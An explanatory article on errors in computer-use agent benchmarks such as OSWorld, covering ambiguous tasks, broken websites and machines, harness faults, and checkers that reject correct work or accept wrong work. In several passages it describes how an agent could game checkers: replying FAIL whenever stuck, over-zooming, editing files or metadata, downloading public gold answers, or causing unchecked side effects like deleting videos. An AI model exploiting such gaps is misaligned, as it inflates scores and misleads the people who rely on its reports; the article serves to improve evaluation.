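# Errors in computer-use agent benchmarks: how faulty tasks and checkers distort scores, and what correcting them changes

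## How a desktop-control benchmark turns a task into a score

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard, and sometimes also through code. For example, if a user asks it to update a bookkeeping sheet, the agent opens the receipts, reads them and fills in the cells. Researchers measure these agents with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks. Each task has a computer in a prepared state and a checker, a program that inspects the computer after the agent stops and marks the task as passed or failed. Papers also call the checker an evaluator, verifier or grader. The headline score is the success rate, the share of tasks marked as passed.

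People write the tasks and the checkers, and they make mistakes. Some tasks are impossible as worded, and some checkers fail correct work or pass wrong work. A reported success rate can therefore overstate or understate the agent's ability. Following a single task through to its verdict shows how this happens.

### One task from start to finish

The example comes from OSWorld, the benchmark that Xie, Zhang and colleagues describe in *OSWorld* (2024) and built on Ubuntu, a common version of the Linux operating system. The user asks, "Could you help me set the default video player as VLC?", referring to a free media player. The request has a short configuration file, and OSWorld's documentation explains its fields. In the 2025 edition of the benchmark, the file contains the following:

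| Field | Value in the VLC task | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| instruction | the request above | the text that the agent receives |
| source | a question on the forum Super User | where the authors found the task |
| snapshot | vlc | the saved machine state to start from (newer files rely on config instead) |
| config | empty | extra preparation, such as downloading or opening files |
| related_apps | vlc, os | the programs involved |
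| evaluator: result | default_video_player | what to fetch from the machine afterwards |
| evaluator: expected | must include "vlc.desktop" | the correct answer |
| evaluator: func | check_include_exclude | the function that compares the two |
| proxy, fixed_ip | false, false | whether the task needs special network settings |
| possibility_of_env_change | low | how likely it is that outside changes will spoil the task |

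The run begins when the benchmark resets a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, to a saved snapshot, so every agent starts from the same desktop. The VLC task needs no further preparation, but the bookkeeping task's config field holds instructions to download a spreadsheet and several photographed receipts and to open the spreadsheet on screen.

The agent then receives the request and a screenshot. Some set-ups add the accessibility tree, a text description of the on-screen buttons and menus that Linux keeps for screen readers and similar aids. The agent replies with one or more lines of code that click at given coordinates, type text or press keys. The benchmark runs the code and returns a new screenshot, and the cycle repeats. An agent might open Ubuntu's settings and pick VLC from a list, or change the setting with one command in a terminal. It can also reply with WAIT, with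 DONE if it considers the task finished, or with FAIL if it considers the task impossible. The exchange ends when the agent replies with DONE or FAIL or reaches the step limit, the maximum number of turns. The stored record of screenshots, actions and reasoning is called the trajectory.

The checker then runs, starting with any cleanup steps in the file, such as bringing a window to the front and saving the open document. Next, a small program called a getter fetches the relevant part of the machine's final state, which here is the name of the application registered for playing videos. Linux identifies an application by a name ending in ".desktop", according to ManKier's *xdg-mime* manual page, so the comparison function only has to test whether the fetched text includes "vlc.desktop". The task scores 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't.

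Linux keeps a separate default application for each file type, so even for this simple check, whoever writes the getter has to decide which video formats count. An agent that changed the default for only one format could pass or fail depending on that decision.

Many other tasks produce a file. To score these, the checker compares the agent's result with a gold answer, which is a stored correct file, value or state. OSWorld's setup tutorial uses the example of removing all highlighted words from a document. One getter copies the agent's document out of the virtual machine, another downloads the gold document, and the comparison function receives both. The function checks that the two documents match, then that no text in the agent's version has a yellow background. The agent fails the task if either check fails. A task can also combine several comparisons with "and", or with "or" to accept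 more than one right answer.

Xie and colleagues put the whole procedure formally as a partially observable Markov decision process, the usual mathematical description of acting with incomplete information. The machine has a full state in a set S, of which the agent sees only part; the agent chooses actions from a set A; and the instruction is a goal in a set G. A reward function r: S × A × G → [0, 1] gives the score at the last step. Most checkers return only 0 or 1, though the definition leaves room for a fraction when the agent has partly succeeded. Over N tasks, the success rate is

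success rate = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N) / N.

On a benchmark of 369 tasks, one wrong verdict changes the score by 0.27 percentage points, and ten wrong verdicts in the same direction change it by 2.7.

Apart from declaring FAIL on an impossible task, the actions a model takes do not affect its score. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, points out that a model loses no points for reaching the target state through unexpected actions. This rule is sensible because people also do the same job in different ways, but it makes the score's accuracy depend entirely on the checker's description of the final state.

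### The benchmark as published in 2024

OSWorld's 369 tasks cover the operating system and eight applications, and 101 of them need more than one application. The authors, nine of them computer science students who did the annotation, took requests from forums, tutorials and video tips, and borrowed 84 tasks from earlier benchmarks. They wrote 134 different checking functions, which have to read results from wherever each application stores them. The work took about 1,800 hours over three months. For each task, two authors who had not written it tried it out before release.

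| Application | Tasks | Infeasible on purpose | Where the checkers mostly look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | 24 | 5 | system settings and files |
| LibreOffice (spreadsheets, documents, slides) | 117 | 2 | the saved file, often against a gold file |
| Chrome | 46 | 3 | the running browser and the page's code |
| VLC | 17 | 3 | configuration file, player status, output files |
| Thunderbird (email) | 15 | 1 | profile files; the screen's text for unsent mail |
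| VS Code (programming) | 23 | 5 | edited files and editor settings |
| GIMP (image editing) | 26 | 10 | the output image or GIMP's configuration |
| Several applications | 101 | 1 | a mixture of these |

Eight *OSWorld* tasks involve Google Drive and often fail to start because of network or login problems. The University of Hong Kong's XLANG Lab, which maintains the benchmark, says on the project page that testers may leave these tasks out, so published scores may cover either 369 or 361 tasks.

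The third column of the table includes 30 infeasible tasks, about 8% of the total. The benchmark's designers made these impossible on purpose, by asking for a feature that the software has dropped or never had, and the right response is FAIL. A broken task, by contrast, is one that its designers believed to be sound but that no one can complete as released. Infeasible tasks test whether an agent can recognise an impossible request, but an agent that replied FAIL to every task in the benchmark would still earn 8.1%. Only five of the 26 combinations of model and input that Xie and colleagues tested in 2024 scored higher than that.

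The best agent, OpenAI's GPT-4 working from the accessibility tree, scored 12.24%. Agents that had only screenshots scored at most 5.80%. Computer science students new to the software completed 267 of the same 369 tasks, or 72.36%. That figure is OSWorld's baseline for human-level performance, and later reports describe the 60-point gap between it and the best agent as closing.

### Three versions under similar names

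OSWorld came out in April 2024. Its maintainers released OSWorld-Verified on 28 July 2025. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes it as an in-place upgrade that kept the same repository and largely the same tasks but fixed about 300 reported problems. OSWorld 2.0, released on 26 June 2026, is a new and much harder benchmark of 108 long tasks.

Epoch AI observes that people still call the corrected benchmark "OSWorld" rather than "OSWorld-Verified". A score labelled "OSWorld" may therefore refer to the 2024 tasks or to the corrected ones.

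The typical task in *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, compared with roughly two minutes in the first OSWorld. Because a single pass or fail gives little information about work of that length, *OSWorld 2.0* divides each task into an average of 27 checkpoints. An agent receives a partial score for the checkpoints it meets, but the main success rate still counts only the tasks it completes in full. Most checkpoints test files and states as before, while AI models acting as judges supply 11.5% of the total score.

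In mid-2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, eleven points above the 2024 human baseline. But it completed only 20.6% of the tasks on OSWorld 2.0, the best result of any agent tested.

### The harness

A language model needs a harness to operate a computer. This is the software that sends it screenshots, carries out its actions and limits its steps. The harness also supplies the standing instructions, which in the 2024 experiments included advice not to give up too easily, and controls how much of the history the model receives. Xie and colleagues gave their models the three most recent steps and stopped them after 15 steps.

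Such settings can change scores substantially. When XLANG Lab ran OpenAI's o3 model on OSWorld-Verified under different step limits, its success rate ranged from 9.1% to 23.0%. Even moving Ubuntu's dock of icons from the left of the screen to the right improved performance slightly, according to *CUA eval extra information*, OpenAI's January 2025 technical note on its own agent.

Other harnesses change the kind of work the agent does. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) lets an agent on OSWorld 2.0 run shell commands as well as click, whereas the main official baselines typically only click and type. XLANG Lab's leaderboard therefore separates single models from "agentic frameworks", in which one model may plan while another finds the right spot on the screen. Scores for the same model under different harnesses may not be comparable, because each score measures the model and harness together.

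### Where errors can enter

A task starts with a written request, which can be ambiguous. In the tutorial's shortened version, "remove all highlighted words" could mean deleting the words or only clearing the colour. The checker searches for leftover yellow, which suggests the second meaning, but the agent never sees the checker. An agent that deletes the words may therefore fail even though it read the request reasonably.

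A clearly worded task can still be faulty because of the environment it runs in. The UK government's AI Security Institute has its own implementation of *OSWorld*, which leaves out the Thunderbird tasks because their login details are invalid and error windows pop up in front of the agent. Tasks that use live websites can also break when the sites change. One Chrome task is to save a certain blog post as a PDF under its default filename, and the getter looks for a file with exactly that name. If the blogger changed the post's title, the default filename would change too, and the getter would find nothing.

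The checker can also err, either by marking a correct result as failed (a false rejection) or by marking a wrong result as passed (a false acceptance). The highlighting checker is prone to false acceptances because it searches for one exact shade of yellow. An agent that turned the highlights green and left the text alone would pass, provided that the gold document keeps the words.

A harness's step limit can hide an agent's ability. Xie and colleagues considered 15 steps enough for most tasks, which is probably right. But by the count that Epoch AI cites, about 12% of the tasks need more than 20 separate clicks or keystrokes. An agent that performs one action per step would run out of steps on all of these, however capable it was.

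The human reference is the last place where errors can enter the comparison. Like any other success rate, it depends on who attempted the tasks, which tasks they attempted, and the checkers' faults. XLANG Lab compared agents' results on the repaired tasks in OSWorld-Verified with the human success rate of about 72% from the original study, in which students had worked on the tasks before they were repaired.

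## Faults in the tasks and in the computers they run on

An agent can fail a task before the checker runs because of a fault in the instruction, a website, the virtual machine or the software that delivers its clicks and keystrokes. Most of these faults make the score too low by stopping a capable agent from passing. Others make the result depend on luck, and a few can give an agent points it doesn't deserve.

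### Instructions with more than one reading

In one OSWorld task, the agent gets a set of slides and an instruction to "align the first textbox on slide 3 to the right", with similar instructions for slides 4 and 5. This could mean aligning the text inside the box or moving the box itself. On two of the slides, several text boxes also form a single group, so "the first textbox" could mean the top box or the whole group. The intended answer is to align only the text in the top box. An agent that moves the box to the right-hand side of the slide fails, even though that is a reasonable reading of the instruction.

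The two reviewers at Epoch AI disagreed about this task. One considered it fatally ambiguous, while the other thought that "align" more naturally refers to text and that the intended reading was the best guess. They noticed that reviewers who were more familiar with the conventions for slides, images or code were less likely to call an instruction fatally ambiguous. Someone who makes slides every week probably connects "align right" with the text alignment button and may not notice the other reading.

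Reviewers can also disagree about what a benchmark should measure. Epoch AI grants that employers often give vague instructions and that a good assistant guesses what they mean, but it regards guessing as a separate skill from operating a computer. That seems right for a score that people read as a measure of computer use, because an agent that cannot align anything gets the same 0 on the slide task as an agent that aligned the wrong thing.

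XLANG Lab found many more instructions of this kind when it repaired the benchmark. Some tasks in the image editor GIMP did not specify whether to resize the whole image or one of its layers, which can each have their own size. Another task asked for a green background without specifying whether light green was acceptable. "Fill all blank cells" could refer to the whole spreadsheet or to one table in it; the later wording that Epoch AI quotes specifies the range B1:E30.

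Ambiguity does the most damage when it concerns whether a task is possible. Downloading an image is easy with a browser, but the benchmark treats downloading one "in GIMP" as infeasible, and some instructions did not say whether to use the browser or GIMP. Another task asks the agent to switch off Bluetooth on a machine where Bluetooth is already unavailable. One agent might reply DONE because Bluetooth is off, and another might reply FAIL because there is no working switch. Both have understood the situation equally well, but if the checker accepts only one reply, the point depends on which one the agent happened to choose. An agent could even earn it without finding the Bluetooth settings. The fault therefore adds noise to scores rather than shifting them all in the same direction.

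Some tasks are worded as requests for advice rather than action. In one, the user complains that Chrome opens funbrain.com at every launch and ends with "What should I do?" An agent that only explains how to change the start page answers the question but fails the task, because the browser is unchanged. The harness's standing instructions usually include a direction to act, which helps, so how much this fault lowers the score depends on the harness as well as the model.

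Other instructions refer to something that nobody can identify. In one task, a user asks for a spreadsheet of the films they haven't seen from the "IMDB Top 30 list", but Epoch AI's reviewers could not work out which list this was. Even an agent that does everything else correctly will pass only if it happens to pick the list used for the gold answer. This fault makes the score too low for every agent, however capable.

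### Websites that change or refuse access

Reviewers agree much more readily about which tasks depend on the live internet. For *CUA-SPEEDRUN*, a study of how fast agents work, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) had three people independently judge whether each of OSWorld's 369 tasks requires the agent to interact with a live public service. The three gave the same answer for 362 tasks. Aggarwal and colleagues kept only the 295 tasks that all three considered independent of such services, which excluded a fifth of the benchmark. Epoch AI put the share of tasks that rely on live internet data at about 10%.

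The most fragile example is a request to find the cheapest hotel in New York City for two adults next weekend. Its checker looks for certain elements on the agent's open TripAdvisor page by their absolute XPaths. An absolute XPath is an address that starts at the top of the page's code and lists each step down to an element, such as the second block, then the third block inside it. If TripAdvisor adds a banner near the top, the old address can point to the wrong element or to nothing. A checker that may have worked perfectly on the day of release can then fail to recognise the page, even if the agent has found the right hotel.

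Websites changed in other ways too. Apple changed the URL format of its product comparison page, and the URL had served as evidence that an agent had chosen the right products. Rentalcars.com started loading parts of its pages only when a visitor needed them. Speedtest.net removed its option to export results as a CSV file, which made a task that depended on the export impossible. An agent that notices this and replies FAIL is correct, but a checker written before the change gives it no credit. To an agent, the broken task looks the same as one that was infeasible from the start.

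Travel and reservation tasks can also break more gradually, as their dates expire or venues close. A task may ask for a date "next month", or for a place at a particular venue that no longer has anything free. XLANG Lab replaced Albion Basin in one reservation task because it was no longer available, and lengthened the booking periods in others from four months to at least eight.

Even a site that hasn't changed can block the agent. Google's search page and several shopping sites showed CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated visitors. Connections to the games shop Steam timed out, and NBA.com blocked visitors from some regions. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a failed attempt from AssistantBench, a benchmark of questions that agents answer by searching the open web. While looking for a place to eat, the agent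 got an error from the search engine DuckDuckGo, switched to Google and ran into a CAPTCHA.

Such blocks depend on the machine's internet address and on how strictly the site screens for bots that day. The same model can therefore get different results in two laboratories, or in two tests at the same laboratory. Because a block can only lower a score, this noise reduces the average score.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that by mid-2025, changes to websites had broken 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks in *OSWorld*, causing the benchmark to underestimate the open-source agent UI-TARS by 28 percentage points on those 46 tasks. Thirteen tasks are 28% of 46, so the two figures are consistent only if UI-TARS would otherwise have passed all 13, which would be surprising for an agent that passed 40% of OSWorld-Verified as a whole. The 28 points look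 more like the largest possible loss than the likely one. On the full set of 369 tasks, the loss would be at most 3.5 points.

Drift also affects benchmarks without a graphical desktop. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench, which tests agents that work through text commands, found 28 tasks that needed repair. According to *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), 43% of those tasks had drifted.

### Machines that start in the wrong state

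The setup steps that run before the agent takes over can also go wrong. One task asks the agent to copy a screenshot to "where my cursor is located" in a document. To position the cursor, the setup program presses the Down key eight times, a hundredth of a second apart, which should move it from the first line to the ninth.

This works only if LibreOffice Writer has already opened the document. The eight presses take less than a tenth of a second, and the older setup program did not wait for the document to open before moving on to the next step. If Writer was still loading, it missed some or all of the keystrokes, and the cursor stayed too high. An agent could then insert the screenshot exactly where the cursor was and fail, because the gold answer has the screenshot on the ninth line.

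Slow machines made this more likely. When XLANG Lab moved the benchmark to Amazon's cloud computers, LibreOffice at first took a minute to open, because the cloud service fetched parts of the virtual disk only when a program needed them. The same agent giving the same replies could therefore pass a task on a fast computer and fail it on a slow one. XLANG Lab has since made the setup program wait.

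Other tasks started with files or fonts missing. The benchmark's files used to be stored on Google Drive, which temporarily blocked all downloads when too many people requested the files. Some machines lacked fonts that the documents and slides used. When an office program can't find a font, it substitutes another whose letters may be wider or narrower, which can move line breaks and text. An agent can edit such a document correctly and still produce a file whose formatting differs from the gold answer. Both problems make scores too low.

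The clearest case is an OSWorld task about the battery percentage, which no agent could complete because the released virtual machine had no battery. Dong and colleagues found that /sys/class/power_supply, the folder where Linux lists a computer's batteries and chargers, was empty on that machine. The task's writers did not intend it to be infeasible, so an agent that correctly reported the missing battery also failed.

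Moving a benchmark to a different kind of machine can create new faults of this sort. The AI Security Institute's version of OSWorld runs in Docker, which isolates programs from the rest of a computer without simulating a complete machine. Some tasks need systemd, which starts and manages Ubuntu's background services, or depend on other conditions that do not hold in Docker. The Institute leaves these tasks out, along with all Chrome and Thunderbird tasks and, by default, those that need a network connection. Its version supports 246 of the 369 tasks.

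Even among the tasks it kept, one fault lasted until April 2026. Some checkers read the terminal's command history file to see whether the agent used the right command. The terminal normally writes to this file only when the user closes the terminal, so an agent could type the correct command, leave the terminal open and fail. The Institute fixed this with one line that makes the terminal save each command immediately.

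*Efficient Agent Training for Computer Use* (2025) describes a repair of WindowsAgentArena, a Windows benchmark modelled on OSWorld that had similar problems. After the setup steps had finished, its virtual machines often had an unstable network connection, ran slowly or had failed to launch a program. In Terminal-Bench, the limits on memory, processing power and time also caused problems, because each contributor had chosen limits to suit their own computer. *Benchmarks as Software* reports that 29% of the tasks that needed repair had environment faults, which it attributes to these limits.

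A faulty starting state usually lowers an agent's score, but it can also raise it. If a program has frozen, an agent has good reason to reply FAIL, which is the correct reply to OSWorld's 30 infeasible tasks. On those tasks, the agent then passes without having recognised that the request was impossible. *Efficient Agent Training for Computer Use* found that a weaker model scored markedly higher than a stronger one on infeasible tasks, and removed all such tasks from its version of the Windows benchmark. In OSWorld, faulty starting states should still lower scores more than they raise them, because FAIL is the wrong reply to the other 339 tasks.

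### Actions that change on the way to the desktop

Even a correct action on a correctly prepared machine has to pass through several pieces of software. The harness translates the model's reply into a command, and another program turns the command into key presses and mouse movements. If either step goes wrong, the trajectory can look as though the model pressed the wrong key.

Aggarwal and colleagues built a set of tests called CUA-AutoDebug to separate the two kinds of mistake. The tests run a small desktop application that records every key press, click and piece of text it receives. They compare this record with the intended input and also check that a click reaches its target, a drag moves the object, and the typed text matches the request. For shortcuts that the operating system would intercept, the tests record their keys before they reach the application.

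In the first round, the researchers used no model. They sent predetermined actions straight to the virtual machine through SSH, a standard way of running commands on another computer, and PyAutoGUI, the Python library that OSWorld's agents also use to control the mouse and keyboard. They listed 100 cases, from single clicks to sequences of several actions. The interface did not support six of these, and the researchers ran each of the other 94 five times. Of those 94 cases, 83 passed and 11 failed. Five failures involved characters outside the basic English set, four involved named keys, one involved a symbol that needs the Shift key, and one involved text that the command line wrongly treated as an instruction.

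The second round adds the model and its harness. The model receives a simple request, such as clicking a coloured square, and the researchers compare its reply with the action the harness carried out and the input the application received. The error is the model's if the reply was wrong, and the harness's if the reply was right but the action was wrong. For example, one model's stated plan was to triple-click, but it sent the command for a double-click, which counts as the model's error.

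| Where the error arose | Requested action | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SSH and PyAutoGUI | type "<" | ">" appeared |
| SSH and PyAutoGUI | type accented text | the accented letters were missing |
| SSH and PyAutoGUI | type the name of a shell variable | a file path appeared in its place |
| SSH and PyAutoGUI | press Menu or Enter on the number pad | nothing |
| SSH and PyAutoGUI | turn on Caps Lock, then type | lowercase letters appeared |
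| Harness for Google's Gemini | scroll down by five clicks of the wheel | the page scrolled up by 600 |
| Harness for Google's Gemini | press F5 or Page Down | the key's name appeared as text |
| Harness for Alibaba's Qwen3.5 | click with the middle button | nothing |
| Harness for Alibaba's Qwen3.5 | click while holding Ctrl | the harness released Ctrl before the click |
| Harness for Alibaba's Qwen3.5 | move the pointer, then scroll or drag | the pointer moved and nothing else happened |

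These errors can ruin a task in ways that are hard to spot afterwards. If an agent types a spreadsheet formula to mark every value below 50 but "<" arrives as ">", the formula marks the values above 50 and the checker correctly rejects the file. If a harness releases Ctrl too early, an agent that tries to Ctrl-click five files ends up with only the last one selected.

An error lowers the score more when more tasks need the affected input. Few tasks require accented letters, but many require scrolling. Until Aggarwal and colleagues corrected it, the Gemini harness failed all six repetitions of the scrolling test. The shell-variable error comes from sending text through a command line, so a benchmark that delivers its commands another way may not have it.

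Faults in a harness also distort comparisons between models. A broken website affects every agent that tries to use it, whereas the reversed scrolling affected only models that ran in the Gemini harness. Aggarwal and colleagues fixed the errors in their own system, and all 94 supported cases then passed all five times.

It is not always clear whether the agent or the computer is at fault. *WindowsWorld* (2026), a benchmark of office work on Windows, describes agents that typed through PyAutoGUI on a machine with a Chinese keyboard setting. Windows interpreted the keystrokes as Pinyin, the spelling of Chinese in Latin letters, so the text came out garbled. Some keystrokes also triggered shortcuts that led to errors in opening files. The paper concludes that agents need to be more aware of the language settings around them. By the standard of CUA-AutoDebug, though, a model that requested the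 right text made no error. Both views are partly right. A careful agent would see the garbled text in the next screenshot and could paste the words instead, but recovering this way takes extra steps, and an agent with few steps left may run out.

Newer harnesses avoid part of the problem. The one in *Harness Tax for GUI Agents* (2026) types plain English characters and pastes everything else, but it still requires exact key names. For the system key, it accepts "win" but not "super", the usual name on Linux.

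An agent can also receive an outdated screenshot. A typical system takes two to three seconds to carry out an action and return a new screenshot, which happens to give most programs enough time to redraw. Aggarwal and colleagues built a version that returns the screenshot within 2 to 28 milliseconds. In one run, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra opened the "Save As" window but received a screenshot without it because the program had not drawn it yet. The model requested another screenshot 5.8 seconds later, which showed the window.

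Over five runs of 50 OSWorld tasks, the faster system cut the time the computer needed per task from 12.7 seconds to 0.3. But the average task took longer, rising from 89.5 seconds to 99.0, because the model waited more and took more steps. Under a 15-step limit, like the one in the first OSWorld experiments, a few outdated screenshots could turn a pass into a failure.

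## Checkers that reject correct work or accept wrong work

An agent can understand the request, work on a machine without faults, finish the job and still score 0. The checker scores the work by testing only a few facts that its author chose in advance, such as the value in one cell or the name of one file. Dong and colleagues propose that a checker should test exactly what the task's instruction states. A checker can reject correct work if it adds requirements to the instruction, or accept wrong work if it leaves some out.

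### Correct work that fails

Sometimes the gold answer is wrong. One OSWorld task asks the agent to export a table, write code that finds the "medium price" (evidently the median) after filling empty cells with the average, and save the number in a text file. The gold answer is 24.93, but Epoch AI calculated 25.27. The checker therefore rejects a correct calculation and accepts one that repeats the task author's mistake. Allowing a margin of 0.5 would make the checker accept 25.27, but it would still accept 24.93.

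Other checkers require something that the instruction never mentions. In a car rental task, the user wants to see cars available at Boston's Logan airport "from the 10th to the 11th of next month", sorted by number of seats. The checker also requires a time of 12 PM on both days. If noon is the website's default, most agents will pass by leaving the time unchanged, and the fault will show only when an agent picks another time or the website changes its default.

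*Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a less clear-cut case. The task asks for a new column in a spreadsheet whose table fills columns A and B. The agent put the new column in D and failed because the checker reads only column C. The request doesn't rule out column D, but most people would put the new column next to the others, and some would agree that the agent should fail.

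The most common difficulty is probably that everyday tasks have several good results and the author thought of one. XLANG Lab found many such cases when it repaired the benchmark:

- One task asks the agent to join two CSV files, which store tables as plain text. Each file can start with a header row that names the columns, and the instruction does not specify whether the joined file should keep the second header.
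- Another asks for double line spacing in the first two paragraphs of a document, which have an empty line between them. Selecting both paragraphs at once changes the empty line too, while selecting them one at a time leaves it alone. The checker accepted only one of these.
- Some checkers rejected spreadsheet formulas that were worded differently from the gold answer but did the same job. For example, =A1+A2 and =SUM(A1:A2) give the same total for two numbers, but a comparison of their text finds a mismatch.

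The same lack of foresight can cause a checker to fail an agent that completes a task and pass one that gives up. The benchmark's creators marked a task about customising the background of VS Code as infeasible because the built-in options were not enough, overlooking that an agent could install an extension to do it. In another task, the user asks for Chrome's menus in Korean. Cui and colleagues report that an agent made the change with shell commands but was marked as failing, which they attribute to a checker that allows only one solution. The task file in the 2025 edition lists the task as infeasible, so an agent can pass only by replying FAIL.

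### Wrong work that passes

In one task, a user has a spreadsheet open at 260% zoom, complains that the cells are too big to click on, and asks the agent to "zoom out a little bit". The checker tests only whether the zoom level has gone down. Epoch AI found that clicking one end of the zoom bar could reduce the zoom to 10%, which makes the sheet useless, and the agent would still pass. Any lower limit would have been somewhat arbitrary, since "a little bit" has no exact value, but almost any limit would have improved the checker.

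The checker in this example tests the right property too loosely, but a checker can also leave out a property altogether. *OSWorld 2.0* gives the example of a task that asks for the shortest walking route, whose checker looks only at the places the route passes through, so a driving route through the same places would earn credit. The benchmark's designers looked for gaps like this before release, including ways to earn points by editing files, browser storage or a project's metadata without doing the work.

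A lax checker produces a false acceptance only if an agent submits wrong work that the checker fails to catch, and this may be rare. Cui and colleagues reviewed every attempt that OSWorld-Verified's checkers had passed in their experiments and found no false acceptances. For example, an agent that genuinely tries to zoom out a little might stop at 150%, which deserves a pass. Lax checkers matter more when developers train an agent on their results, because the agent is rewarded if it stumbles on a shortcut that the checker accepts.

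### Passing a task by giving up

OSWorld's infeasible tasks have the loosest checkers, because they test only whether the agent replied FAIL, without requiring a reason. An agent that declares every task impossible scores 8.1% (30 of 369 tasks), or 8.3% if the testers leave out the Google Drive tasks. The same agent would score 38.5% on the GIMP tasks, where 10 of 26 are infeasible, and 21.7% on the VS Code tasks, but only 1.7% on the LibreOffice tasks.

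Nobody would mistake this agent for a capable one. An agent that gives up only when it is stuck is harder to spot. Suppose that an agent completes a share p of the 339 feasible tasks and replies FAIL on a share q of the 30 infeasible ones. Then

success rate = (339p + 30q) / 369.

Two agents that are equally good at operating a computer can score 8.1 points apart. Suppose each completes 40% of the feasible tasks. If one always replies DONE when it gets stuck, its q is 0 and it scores 36.7%. If the other always replies FAIL, its q is 1 and it scores 44.9%. Replying FAIL doesn't lower the second agent's score on the feasible tasks, because it was going to fail those anyway.

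Some of that difference is fair, because a user would rather hear "I couldn't do this" than a false report of success. But an agent that calls a task impossible whenever it gets stuck has not shown that it can recognise an impossible request.

### One checker in three versions

In another case from Cui and colleagues, the agent has to identify a photograph of Mount Hua in China and rename the file after it. The checker's list of accepted names includes "Mount Hua.jpg", "Hua.jpg" and "Huashan Mountain.jpg". The agent failed because it chose "Mount Huashan.jpg", another common name for the mountain. A more lenient checker could avoid such false rejections, but it also tends to accept more wrong work.

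Suppose the checker looks only at file names. It could require an exact match with "Mount Hua.jpg", be tolerant and accept any name that contains "hua" regardless of case, or accept any of the three listed names as a gold answer. The table applies all three versions to the same six results.

| The agent's result | A sensible person's verdict | Exact match | Tolerant match | Several gold answers |
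|---|---|---|---|---|
| the right photo, named "Mount Hua.jpg" | correct | pass | pass | pass |
| the right photo, named "Hua.jpg" | correct | **fail** | pass | pass |
| the right photo, named "Mount Huashan.jpg" | correct | **fail** | pass | **fail** |
| the right photo, named "Huangshan.jpg" | wrong: a different mountain | fail | **pass** | fail |
| the right photo, named "Mount Tai.jpg" | wrong: a different mountain | fail | fail | fail |
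| the wrong photo, named "Mount Hua.jpg" | wrong | **pass** | **pass** | **pass** |

Bold type marks the wrong verdicts. The exact match rejects two correct results. The tolerant match accepts both, but it also accepts Huangshan, a mountain in another province whose name starts with the same three letters. The list of gold answers correctly rejects Huangshan, but it also rejects "Mount Huashan.jpg" because it includes only the answers its author thought of.

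Allowing for small differences in spelling works no better. Many programs measure how similar two texts are by counting the letters one must add, remove or change to turn one into the other. Turning "Mount Hua" into "Mount Huashan", another name for the same mountain, takes four changes, while turning it into "Mount Tai", a different mountain, takes only three. A checker that allows enough changes to accept "Mount Huashan" would therefore also accept "Mount Tai".

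All three versions accept the wrong photo in the last row because none of them checks the image. Adding a test that compares the image with a stored copy would catch this error without rejecting any of the correct results. The trade-off therefore applies when an author adjusts how strict one test is. Adding a missing test or another valid gold answer can reduce one kind of error without increasing the other, though it takes more work for each task.

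How strict a checker should be also depends on its use. In a benchmark, a false acceptance and a false rejection each change the score by one task. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards for successful attempts, false acceptances are worse. Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, point out that a false acceptance reinforces the wrong behaviour by rewarding a failed attempt, while a false rejection mostly slows learning. A checker used for training should therefore lean towards strictness.

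### What the final state leaves out

A checker can miss failures outside the part of the machine it reads. The checker in the VLC task from the first section reads one setting, so an agent that changed the setting and also deleted the user's videos would pass. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma, et al., 2026) describes similar side effects on shopping sites, such as an agent that buys the requested product and adds a warranty nobody asked for. A checker that looks only for the product would accept that order.

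Checker programs are poorly suited to catching damage caused by an agent, because whoever writes the checker would have to list in advance everything the agent might break. The alternative is to compare the whole machine before and after the task, but normal work also changes the browser history, recent-file lists and temporary files, so the comparison would reject many good attempts.

Checkers also usually can't detect how the agent did the task. That doesn't matter when the user only wants the result, but some instructions specify a method, such as closing a frozen program from the command line. Dong and colleagues warn that checking only the outcome would then give credit for a skill the agent never used. In an extreme case, according to Epoch AI, an agent could find the gold answer online and download it, because OSWorld's files are public, though Epoch AI knew of no agent that had done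 so.

A program can check which method an agent used if the method leaves a record, such as the terminal's command history. But each extra test can also reject correct work, as happened when the terminal had not yet saved that history.

Rosset and colleagues give each attempt two marks, one for outcome and one for process. The outcome mark is pass or fail, depending on whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. The process mark is the share of available points the agent earned on a list of criteria, excluding any that turned out not to apply. An agent that finds the right product but reaches a login page it has no password for can get full marks for process and still fail on outcome. An unrequested purchase lowers the process mark and nearly always results in a failed outcome. A person or a language model has to read the trajectory to give these marks.

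### Language models as judges

A model judge receives the instruction and some or all of the trajectory, and labels the agent's attempt a success or failure. It needs no gold answer, so it can accept "Mount Huashan" as the right mountain even if nobody listed the name. It can also catch the unwanted warranty. But it can judge only what the trajectory shows. *OpenComputer* (2026), a set of desktop tasks with program-based checks, notes that many conditions for success are hidden in an application's state. For example, a screenshot of a finished spreadsheet may not show whether the agent saved it.

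Cui and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempt the 361 tasks of OSWorld-Verified, then compared human verdicts with those of the benchmark's own checkers and several model judges, which also ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5. People reviewed every pass and failure, and overturned a failure only if two annotators independently agreed that the work was correct, which happened 34 times. The table shows three of the model judges, with error counts calculated from the reported precision and recall.

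| Source of the verdict | What it examines | Agreement with people | False acceptances | False rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's checkers | selected parts of the final state | 90.6% | 0 | 34 |
| DigiRL's judge | the final screenshot | 73.8% | about 29 | about 65 |
| FullTrajEval | the last 15 screenshots and the agent's actions and replies | 84.7% | about 30 | about 25 |
| VAGEN, the researchers' own system | the trajectory and, if needed, the machine itself | 92.9% | about 14 | about 11 |

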